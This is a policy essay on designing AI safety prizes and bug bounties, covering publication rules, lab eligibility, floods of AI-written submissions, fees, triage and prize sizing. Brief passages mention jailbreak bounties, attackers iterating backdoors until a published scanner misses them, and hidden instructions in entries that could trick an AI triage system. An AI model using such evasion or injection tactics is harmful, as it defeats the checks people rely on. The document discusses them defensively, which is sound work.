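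The timing of a release requirement affects whether teams comply with it. Since 2025, ARC entrants have had to release their work before they receive their official scores on the private test. A team that knew it had come sixth might decide that its method was worth more than the $20,000 prize and keep it secret. The disadvantage of requiring release first is that a team can give away its method and win nothing.

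Earlier release also lets entrants learn from one another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* set aside $75,000 for the best entries published by the end of June or the end of September, months before the final results. Tufa Labs won the June round with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize encouraged rivals to copy it, and Tufa Labs still won the final. This is only one case, but it suggests that a leading team can share its work halfway through without losing its lead.

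Publishing code doesn't guarantee that others can use it, as DARPA found with its finalists' systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* also pays for explanation, offering $275,000 for the highest scores and another $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution. A safety funder could hold back a quarter of the prize until a team unconnected to the winner has installed the tool using only the published instructions.

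### The cost of shutting out proprietary models

An open-release rule excludes most frontier models, because no company is likely to release one openly for $700,000. ARC offers that amount for the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and the prize remains unclaimed even though Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100%. The rule suits ARC, which wants a method that everyone can run. But if a funder urgently needed the result, the same rule would exclude the system able to deliver it.

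The loss used to be larger. Nitarach notes that commercial models with enough computing power solved all 50 problems in AIMO's second round, while the best open entry solved 34. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) tested software that makes a model review and revise its own answers. With this software, the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on 2026 olympiad problems in mathematics, physics and informatics, and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in chemistry. The gap may be wider in safety research, where a problem is less likely to have a clear answer that a model can check its work against.

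A funder can also distinguish between the tools used to develop an entry and the entry itself. Nicky Case and Nora Danger, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to help with code and research for an ARC puzzle solver, but the solver contains no neural network. A company could likewise use its best private model to design a monitor that runs on an open model, then publish the monitor. A safety funder should state explicitly that this is allowed, because cautious companies may otherwise not enter.

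### When publication would be dangerous

Some safety research outputs can do harm if published. A funder that required the winner of a biosafety jailbreak contest to publish the jailbreak would be paying someone to help attackers. Publishing defensive tools also carries some risk, because people who plant backdoors can run a published scanner on their own models and keep changing the backdoor until the scanner misses it.

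The rules should therefore separate payment from publication. Entrants would first send their work privately to a reviewer named in the rules. The reviewer could order immediate release, delay release for 90 days while developers fix the flaw, or restrict the work to organisations that need it. The winner would be paid on the same date whatever the reviewer decides, and so would have no financial reason to argue that dangerous work was safe. The reviewer shouldn't work for a company whose model has the flaw, because that company might want a delay just to avoid embarrassment.

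Restricting a defensive tool means that fewer people can find its mistakes, and smaller developers may never get access to it. A funder can reduce these problems by publishing the tool's error rates and test conditions, even when it withholds the code.

### Frontier labs and their staff

Companies bring strong models, skilled staff and plenty of hardware, but often need the prize money least. A team of NVIDIA employees won AIMO's second progress prize in 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, they directed the $262,144 to the company's foundation to support charities, and NVIDIA used data and techniques from the project to train its own models. The public also benefited, because the winning system was released openly, but the same money might have made a much bigger difference to a university team.

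One compromise is to let companies compete for a ranking but not for cash, which goes to the best eligible entrant. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a student competition, has a separate *AI Model Track* that admits open and proprietary models and ranks them apart from the students. Each organisation participating in the track may also nominate one jury member, subject to approval. A safety prize with large sums at stake shouldn't copy this nomination rule, particularly if the judges must decide whether a flaw in a nominator's own product counts.

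Organisers who exclude a company also need to decide whether its employees may enter. Someone who works at a frontier lab might enter at weekends using rented computing, and has as good a claim to the money as anyone else. The same person using an unreleased model would have an advantage that no outsider could buy. Organisers can base eligibility on resources rather than employers, allowing staff to win money if they use only models, data and computing available to the public. Staff should still not enter contests that test their employer's products, because they may know where the faults are.

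### Entries that AI agents produce

Requiring entrants to disclose AI assistance makes more sense than banning it, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would mostly punish honest entrants. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger state that they wrote the main text themselves and that Claude assisted with code and research. A safety funder could also ask which models the entrant used, roughly what they cost, and which decisions people made. Judges would then know what to check, and the funder would learn what such work costs before setting the next prize.

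Disclosing AI use shouldn't affect an entry's score if the funder only wants a working tool. A funder looking for talented people needs to know what each entrant contributed. A one-hour interview in which finalists explain their method and respond to a new problem would be more informative than trying to detect AI-written code.

An AI agent can't hold a bank account or sign an agreement, so the rules need to specify which person or organisation receives the money. The simplest choice is whoever registered the entry and directed the agents, since that party took the financial risk. It should also take responsibility for what the agents did, including any cheating. The company that rented out the model has already received its fee, and its contract usually gives the customer the rights to the output. Team members should agree in writing how to divide the money when they register, before anyone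 knows how much they will win.

### Credit for earlier work

Most winning entries build on other people's work. In ARC's June round, the second- and third-placed teams both started from ARC's template and replaced its model with the same Google model. The third-placed team also added a system for generating and comparing several possible moves, but switched it off in its best run. The teams won $10,000 and $2,500 respectively, though much of what made their entries work came from Google and ARC.

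A licence that doesn't require attribution makes it easier to leave these contributors out, but the contest rules can still require winners to list the published work they relied on. The Clay Mathematics Institute can include earlier researchers in an award, and a safety funder could make this more predictable by reserving a fixed share for them. With a $200,000 prize, it might reserve $30,000 for up to three earlier contributors who aren't already being paid by a large company for the same work. The judges would choose them from the winner's list and from public nominations. A fixed share gives winners less reason to leave names off, because doing so wouldn't increase their own payment.

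A separate prize for ideas also helps, because a prize for scores alone would give nothing to an idea that doesn't yet score well. An early version of ARC Prize's 2026 rules set aside $450,000 for a Paper Prize. Each paper had to come with a working entry, but the entry didn't need a high score. Case and Danger's method, for example, solved only 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below the contest's winning score, but cost $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the previous year's winning system, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

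### Helping people to enter

The cheapest way for a funder to help entrants is to give them a working example. ARC's starter kit lets people edit a single file on a laptop, test it on real games and submit it with a few commands, without a graphics processor. The funder pays for a few weeks of an engineer's time, and the cost doesn't grow with the number of entrants.

Research computing is expensive. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, announced in 2026, is close to a safety prize. Entrants have to predict, partly from a model's internal activity, whether it would still solve a mathematics problem after the organisers altered it. Teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200 processors, and the organisers test every entry on the same hardware (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). They also run a track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters,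 which poorer teams can study more easily.

At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the maximum allowance of 10,000 hours is worth $30,000 per team. If twenty teams used all of it, they would cost the funder $600,000 and occupy 128 processors for 65 days. A funder could spend less by giving each team 500 hours at first, worth $1,500, and the rest only to teams that beat a simple baseline. Companies sometimes donate computing or model credits, as they did for DARPA's finalists, but this gives entrants a reason to build around the donor's products.

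Stipends help with living costs as well as computing. Suppose five equally good finalists compete for $200,000, and finishing the work would cost each of them $60,000. Each expects to win $40,000, so none should continue. A stipend of a little over $20,000 each would make continuing worthwhile and cost the funder about $100,000. Adding $100,000 to the prize would give them the same incentive, and the funder would keep the money if nobody succeeded. But a bigger prize doesn't help a finalist who can't find $60,000 up front.

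Milestone prizes cost less because the funder pays only the best teams. ARC's two rounds came to $75,000, about 9% of the money on offer for ARC-AGI-3. Milestone prizes can sustain a team that is already doing well, but they arrive too late to help someone who can't afford to start.

Contests with this kind of help reach newcomers. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) reports that the first AIMO round had 1,401 participants. It was the first competition for 392 of them, and 32 of those newcomers finished in the top 100. The money can still go to very few people. Yi-Chia Chen won roughly $450,000 of the nearly $1 million that ARC awarded in 2026. Chen, of Waseda University in Tokyo, had already won two of AIMO's side prizes, according to NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers*. A funder who wants to find many new people should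 limit how much one person can win and offer more small prizes.

### Rules for three different aims

The following rules assume a total budget of $1 million, including any help for entrants.

| Rule | Finding new people | Getting the best result at any cost | Producing a free public tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tight limit on identical hardware | No limit, but entrants report what they used | Limit set at what a typical user would spend |
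| Publication | Code and a short report before final scores | Full method to the judges; public release optional | Code, parameters, data and instructions under Apache 2.0, with a delay if release is dangerous |
| Frontier labs | Ranked but not paid; staff may win using public resources | Admitted and paid | Admitted if they release everything the tool needs |
| Use of AI | Allowed and disclosed; finalists give an interview | Allowed, with full logs for the judges | Allowed and disclosed, with a list of components |
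| Prize money | $750,000 in 50 prizes, one per person | $900,000 for one winner | $800,000, a quarter of it after an outside team installs the tool |
| Other spending | $150,000 in computing credits for 100 teams; $100,000 for a starter kit and interviews | $100,000 for expert checking | $100,000 in stipends for five finalists; $100,000 for a year of maintenance |

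## Handling a flood of AI-written submissions

An AI model can write a plausible entry for a dollar or less, and a person may need hours to find out that it's wrong. Before such models existed, a convincing entry took real work to write, which kept most hopeless ones away. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at the cryptocurrency firm Jump Crypto, says AI has made bugs cheap to find but judging them is still expensive (吳, 2026, *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*).

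Software bug bounties had to deal with floods of AI-written submissions early. AI safety funders can learn from their experience because the same strangers can use the same tools to enter a bounty for flaws in AI models.

### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program that moves data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg started it almost 30 years ago and still leads the project. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and other devices hold about 30 billion copies.

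In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2026 the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of more than $1,100 each.

For years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the invalid reports were hard to recognise. One from May 2025 described an attack on the way curl handles HTTP/3, a web protocol, but the function named as the source of the flaw didn't exist, and the debugging output included as evidence was fake.

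Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, explains that three or four members of curl's seven-person security team looked at each report, each spending 30 minutes to three hours on it. In one week of December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*).

Stenberg tried milder remedies before giving up on payments. In May 2025 he announced that curl would ask every reporter about AI use and instantly ban anyone who sent AI-written junk (Willison 2025). Reporters answered honestly three or four times, then stopped admitting to AI use. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the bounty and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

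Reports fell in February, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, warned that the change of site might explain the drop. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports. The reports that followed were much better and far more numerous. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the rate at about double that of 2025 and the confirmed share at 15–16%. Almost every reporter was using AI.

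The reports improved, but the workload didn't fall. The table assumes three person-hours per report, towards the low end of Stenberg's range of 1.5 to 12.

| | First half of 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15% |
| Hours of review per week | 6 | 21 |
| Hours of review per confirmed flaw | 60 | 20 |
| Confirmed flaws per week | 0.1 | About 1 |

Each confirmed flaw took a third as much time to identify, but the team had three and a half times as much to read. It also had ten times as many flaws to fix, and the three hours don't include the time needed to write a patch or a public warning. Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had become worried about his hours.

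By the autumn, trivial reports had replaced false ones as the main problem. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, while 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong.

curl has reduced the strain partly by refusing reports for a while. It accepted none in July 2026, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October it has handled less serious flaws in public, so that volunteers outside the security team can help to assess them.

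### Did the money attract the junk?

Projects can be flooded with reports without offering rewards, and rewards don't always cause a flood. Stenberg suspected that rewards were a big part of curl's problem, and the drop in February fits that explanation. But curl then received more reports without a bounty than it ever had with one, and at Stenberg's talk in February, somebody from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase. HackerOne's figures for 2025 show no comparable surge at other open-source projects that paid for flaws, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

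Paying for reports may still make a flood worse. Nobody knows how many reports curl would get today if it still paid. The improvement in report quality doesn't show whether ending payment helped, because AI tools improved at about the same time. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when a reader asked what curl had done to get better reports.

curl has also kept getting valuable reports for free. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was the first flaw that curl had rated as high severity since 2023. A safety funder shouldn't conclude from this that payment is unnecessary. curl is famous, so finding a flaw in it is good for a researcher's reputation, and Anthropic was promoting a new service. Few people would spend a month testing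 an obscure monitoring tool for the same reasons.

### Other bounties under strain

On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, such as the programming language Go. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain and pays for security improvements through a separate programme. It has promised an update in early 2027.

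Google had already tried stricter rules in March, when it began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain less important flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some of the reports it was getting described attacks that couldn't work, and others identified real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach.

Oddly, Google was overwhelmed by invalid reports months after Stenberg had said curl's junk reports had stopped. Google's rewards may explain some of the difference, but so may the definition of "valid". About 85% of curl's reports in 2026 weren't vulnerabilities, and around 43% described ordinary bugs, which curl's volunteers were often glad to fix. A company that pays only for vulnerabilities could fairly count all those bug reports as invalid.

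Too many good reports can also force a bounty to close. The TYPO3 project, which develops an open-source system for building websites, closed its public bounty in September 2026 because it had spent the year's budget and could no longer sustain the programme. A funder who pays for every qualifying result needs a cap on total spending, because agents may find qualifying results faster than expected.

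The trend extends well beyond a few projects. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that submissions to HackerOne in the third quarter of 2026 were 130% higher than the previous year. Submissions rose more for public bounties than for private ones. Bounties covering open-source code had the most duplicates, because many people were running similar tools on the same files. The search-software company Elastic, which used to get 600 to 850 reports a year, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing.

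### STOC's experiment with submission rules

Academic conferences face the same problem even though they offer no prize money. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027, and its *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, but two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just grown by 50% and 66%, and submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR had tripled to 60,000.

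The STOC committee limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and required authors to give their names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and the *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper purely because the talk is poor.

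The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. In November, STOC listed 1,665, more than double the usual number, though the rules may have kept it from being higher. A limit of five papers per person prevents anyone from sending 50, but it doesn't reduce the total if thousands of people each send one.

Authors must also submit a video. Making one takes about a day of work that AI can't fully take over, which discourages people from submitting in bulk. Watching all 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours, so the committee doesn't require reviewers to watch them. A safety funder who wants entrants to understand their own arguments could copy the rule for essays. For a monitoring tool that only has to work, requiring a video would put off good engineers for little benefit.

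### Identity checks and limits per person

HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they report to a paid bounty. This makes bans effective, since a banned person can't easily open another account. Verification doesn't stop people from sending many reports.

In a contest held between 9 April and 9 May 2026, Jump Crypto offered $1 million for flaws in Firedancer, software that processes transactions on the Solana cryptocurrency network. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2026) lists identity checks and a working demonstration of each flaw among the requirements. Despite these requirements, 162 people sent 809 reports, about five each, which contained 127 distinct security problems. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, and at one point 299 reports were waiting for review. If each took three hours to review, one full-time reviewer would have needed more than five months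 to clear them.

A limit of two reports per person would have kept the total to 324, but it would have hurt the best researchers most. A funder could instead start everyone at two and raise the limit for anyone whose earlier reports held up.

Limits on entries matter even when a program does all the checking. In the 20-model contest for detecting hidden behaviours, a guesser passes about once in 5,000 tries, so 5,000 guessed entries yield one false winner on average, with a 63% chance of at least one. A single person could send that many with a short script if the organisers didn't check identities, but would have to recruit about 5,000 accomplices if each verified person could enter only once. Lengthening the test helps much more than limiting entries, but an organiser should do both.

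### Evidence that a program can check

An organiser can require a program to confirm an entry's main claim before a person looks at it. curl does something similar for proposed changes to its code, which have to pass about 200 automatic checks before anybody spends time on them. Stenberg says this is why AI-written code has caused the project much less trouble than AI-written vulnerability reports.

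Ordinary programs are better than language models at checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. XBOW, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, reached the top of HackerOne's US rankings after reporting 285 of them. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, explains that XBOW confirms its findings with fixed, repeatable tests because language models can't be trusted to recognise a vulnerability.

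For a jailbreak bounty, each entry could be a file that the organiser's computer runs ten times against a fixed copy of the model and rejects if it works fewer than five times. An audit tool could be submitted as a package that installs itself and processes three practice models. Rejecting an entry would take minutes of computing and no human time.

Requiring a working demonstration would eliminate most invented results, but not trivial ones. A demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, and Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. Anthropic's 45 reports to curl came with demonstrations, and the curl team still spent days deciding that only five mattered. Safety bounties will have the same trouble. A program can confirm that an odd prompt makes a model rude in eight runs out of ten, but somebody still has to decide whether that finding is worth $5,000.

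The organiser can avoid some of this work by running the obvious tools first. If agents find 60 minor faults in a model in a week, the organiser can list them as already known and pay only for new ones. Entrants would then have less reason to submit a standard scanner's output, and the organiser would receive fewer duplicates. Publishing serious faults may be risky, so the organiser can publish digital fingerprints of them instead and reveal the details later.

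### Letting AI do the first sorting

Triage is the first sorting of submissions into those worth expert review and those to reject. HackerOne's agents now process nearly half of its reports, closing those that are clearly spam, duplicates or outside the rules. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple verdicts, but doesn't give error rates. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it.

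The usefulness of an AI filter depends heavily on its error rates. Suppose 1,000 entries arrive and 50 are worth an expert's time. Reading them all would take 3,000 hours. If the filter rejects 90% of the bad entries and 10% of the good ones, experts get 95 bad entries and 45 good ones. Reading those takes 420 hours, or about nine hours per good entry instead of 60.

Losing those five entries is tolerable in a bounty, because someone else will probably report the same flaws. In a contest where only one entry deserves to win, the system has a 10% chance of rejecting it. The risk may be higher for unusual entries, since they least resemble what the system has accepted before.

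Appeals help, but an agent can write an appeal as easily as an entry. If all 860 rejected entrants appealed and a person read each appeal in full, the saving would disappear. An organiser could charge a small fee for each appeal and refund it if the appeal succeeds.

The organiser can also measure the system's mistakes before relying on it, by slipping in 100 entries that experts already know to be good. If the system passes all of them, it probably rejects fewer than 3% of similar entries. Some of these entries should be badly written or use strange methods. This test is more efficient than checking a random sample of rejected entries, because only five of the 860 are good and a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The organiser should also test whether hidden instructions in an entry can make the system accept it. For conceptual essays, where AI judges are less reliable,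 triage should reject only entries that are off-topic, copied or incoherent.

### Fees and deposits

On 28 October 2026 吳 reported that Jump Crypto had started charging one SOL (Solana's currency, worth about $100) for each report of a flaw in Firedancer. The system destroys the money, even if the report is invalid or a duplicate. Reports can't exceed 3,000 characters. Jump Crypto also doubled its usual rewards until 20 November and tripled them for flaws in a new voting system, up to $300,000 for a critical one. Because the fee and the bigger rewards started together, the fee's separate effect will be hard to measure.

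To deter junk entries, a fee must at least equal the profit an entrant can expect from sending one, so it has to grow with the prize. Suppose a junk entry costs $1 to produce and has a 0.1% chance of winning $10,000. It wins $10 on average, for an expected profit of $9, which a non-refundable fee of $9 would remove.

| Prize | Fee that deters a 1-in-1,000 chance | Fee that deters a 1-in-10,000 chance |
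|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $49 | $4 |
| $200,000 | $199 | $19 |
| $300,000 | $299 | $29 |

Jump Crypto's $100 is therefore too little to deter someone with a one-in-1,000 chance at its largest reward. In the 20-model contest, a random guess at the $200,000 prize is worth about $40 on average, so a $40 fee would be enough to deter guessing.

These figures assume that entrants know how poor their chances are. Stenberg thinks many of the people who sent junk reports to curl believed an AI model had found something serious. Someone who expects to win half the time will pay $9, or even $199, at least until they have lost it a few times. Fees work best on people who send hundreds of entries knowing that each one is unlikely to win.

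curl considered a fee and decided against it. Stenberg's reasons were that international payments and refunds create work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. For a student in a poor country, $100 may be more than a week's income. A safety funder could make everyone's first entry free and charge only for later ones, provided that it checks identities.

Returning the money to successful entrants would also be fairer. With a refundable deposit of $100, someone who submits a junk entry with a 0.1% chance of success still loses $99.90 on average. A careful researcher with a 50% chance loses an average of $50, compared with $100 under Jump Crypto's rule. The organiser could also return the deposit to anyone whose entry passes the automatic checks and triage, even if it doesn't win.

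One advantage of destroying forfeited deposits, as Jump Crypto does, is that the organiser gains nothing by rejecting a valid report. An organiser that keeps them profits from every rejection, so entrants would reasonably distrust its verdicts. Giving the deposits to an unrelated charity would remove this incentive without destroying the money.

### Paying people to check

Experts still have to read the entries that remain after filtering, and in mathematics the companies producing the results have started to help pay for this reading. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three because of an error in a plus or minus sign, which also undermined results that depended on it. Some of the remaining 719 have no machine-checked proof, and OpenAI warns that those may contain errors.

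A week later the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-assisted results. OpenAI pledged $5 million of the total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The contributions include AI tools and computing from both companies as well as cash. The $15 million would come to about $21,000 for each of OpenAI's manuscripts, but it also has to cover workshops, conferences and future AI results.

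The foundation chooses who gets the money, which matters because mathematicians may be less willing to report errors to a company that pays them directly. A safety prize could use the same arrangement, with AI developers contributing to a review fund and an independent body hiring the reviewers. The developers would contribute because their models write many of the entries and their products would benefit from the winning tools.

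A funder should work out the cost of review before it announces a prize. For the 1,000 entries in the triage example, paying experts $100 an hour to read everything would cost $300,000, which is more than a $200,000 prize. Triage would cut this to $42,000. The funder could hire reviewers in advance for the hours triage requires and publish the number of entries they can handle. If more arrive, it can close the round early and open another in three months. Some entrants may complain, but a short closure is better than a six-month queue, and curl heard almost no complaints about its month off.

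## Setting the size and deadline as AI research gets cheaper

A prize too small to interest anybody today may be big enough in two years, because the cost of the work keeps falling. The funder therefore has to decide how much extra to pay to get the result sooner.

### How long a prize has to wait

An entrant takes part when *p* × *V*, its chance of winning times the prize, is more than its cost, *c*. Suppose the work costs $10 million today, the cost halves every year, and an entrant has an even chance of winning. A $1 million prize is worth $500,000 to that entrant, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 20, which takes about 4.3 years. A $4 million prize is worth $2 million, and the cost falls that far in about 2.3 years. In general, the wait is

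*T* = *h* × log₂(*c* ÷ (*p* × *V*)),

where *h* is the time it takes for costs to halve. Each doubling of the prize cuts the wait by *h*, until there is no wait left. These figures cover only the time before somebody starts, so a funder has to add the months that the work itself takes.

When costs halve every year, doubling the prize from $2 million to $4 million brings the work forward by a year, which is worthwhile if the funder values having the result a year earlier at more than $2 million. Suppose the prize is *V*, the work starts after *T* years, costs halve every *h* years, and having the result a year earlier is worth *B*. The prize that minimises the total cost of paying and waiting, *V* + *B* × *T*, is then about 1.44 × *B* × *h*, so the best prize is smaller when costs fall faster. If *B* is $2 million and costs halve every year, the best prize is $2.9 million and the work starts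 after 2.8 years. If costs halve every five months, the best prize is $1.2 million and the work still starts sooner, after 1.7 years.

Some results lose most of their value on a particular date. Suppose developers will need a monitor before a new generation of agents comes out in three years, and the monitor takes a year to build. Somebody has to start within two years. The work will cost $2.5 million at that point, so the prize must be at least $5 million.

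### How fast costs are falling

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined AI models' past prices with their results on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. Better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about three a year, and cheaper hardware and competition accounted for the rest. The software engineering test, which is closest to research work, had only 21 data points, so its estimate is much less certain.

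*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and that by December GPT-5.2 needed only about five million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only a factor of three in those eight months, or about a factor of five a year. Epoch AI no longer treats its older analysis of token prices as good evidence. That analysis found that prices at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but it ignored the longer answers that newer models write. A funder who believed the top figure would expect the $10 million project to cost $11,000 next year.

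The table shows how many years pass before the $10 million project is worth entering, still with an even chance of winning.

| Prize | Cost halves every year | Falls 3× a year | Falls 5× a year | Falls 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| $2 million | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| $4 million | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| $8 million | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At the fastest rate, raising the prize from $1 million to $8 million saves only eleven months.

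Falling prices only make a task cheaper if models can do it, so a funder also needs to know which tasks they can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Once models can do a task, its cost can suddenly drop from a researcher's salary to a computing bill. Costs may therefore fall in steps, which makes the date of entry harder to predict than the formula suggests.

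If the trend continued, agents would go from completing 40-hour tasks to completing 2,000-hour projects, about a year's work for one person, in 20 months. I wouldn't base a deadline on that projection.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, and agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with the companies' data on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about 18 months of progress, and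 Naam finds the gap is widening.

### Why a success gets cheaper more slowly than a token

Charts of task length leave out what the work costs, as Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, pointed out. An entrant has to pay for failed attempts as well as the successful one, and somebody has to check them all. If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, and a share *s* of attempts succeed, each success costs

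(*a* + *k*) ÷ *s*.

Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 in agents' time and $500 in a researcher's time to check it, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success then costs $15,000 on average. If agents become ten times cheaper, that falls only to $6,000, and even if agents were free, checking would still cost $5,000 per success. A higher success rate would help more, because it would reduce both the agent cost and the checking cost per success.

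Entrants may also spend the savings on stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. The agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. A team that can only solve a problem with the strongest model won't benefit much when last year's model gets cheaper.

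The costs of experiments and human labor fall even more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 processor is about 37 times more cost-effective than its P100 from 2016, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 still needed about 4.4 hours, more than half the time, to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

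Now suppose that the $10 million project spends $6 million on agents, $2 million on experiments and $2 million on people. Each year, agents get five times cheaper and experiments get 1.5 times cheaper, while the cost of people stays the same.

| | Agents | Experiments | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $10.0 million |
| After one year | $1.2 million | $1.3 million | $2.0 million | $4.5 million |
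| After two years | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $2.0 million | $3.1 million |
| After three years | Under $0.1 million | $0.6 million | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |

The total more than halves in the first year and then falls much more slowly. A $4 million prize, worth $2 million to an entrant with an even chance of winning, would never attract anybody, although the simple formula predicted entry after 2.3 years. A $6 million prize would attract entrants after about 2.2 years. The people's share will shrink if agents take over more of their work, but this may take longest in the parts of safety research that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own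 work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

A funder can measure the trend for its own problem instead of relying on benchmarks. It could pay a small team to attempt a smaller version of the task every six months, and record the computing cost, the hours people spent and the share of attempts that succeeded. The low average cost per successful task in DARPA's cyber contest is a reminder to define "success" as the whole result that the prize pays for.

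### Fixed, growing, shrinking and staged prizes

The next table returns to the simple case, in which the whole cost starts at $10 million and halves every year.

| Design | When the work starts | Prize money paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prize of $4 million | 2.3 years | $4 million | The funder has to guess the cost |
| $1 million, growing by 50% a year | 2.7 years | $3.0 million | Teams may hold back finished work |
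| $4 million, shrinking by 25% a year | 4.0 years | $1.3 million | The offer may stay too low for years |
| Four stages worth $1 million each | 2.3 years | Up to $4 million | Four criteria to write and judge |

A fixed prize is the easiest to explain, but its deadline has to fall after the work becomes worthwhile. A $1 million prize with a three-year deadline would attract nobody here. A deadline is still useful when only one team can win, because that team gains by waiting for its costs to fall further. If it discounts future money at 15% a year, it will wait until its cost is about a sixth of its expected winnings. For the $4 million prize, that takes 4.9 years, although the work becomes worthwhile after 2.3. A three-year deadline would make the team start sooner, since it would still expect a profit of $750,000. Competition has a similar effect, because a team that waits may lose to a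 rival.

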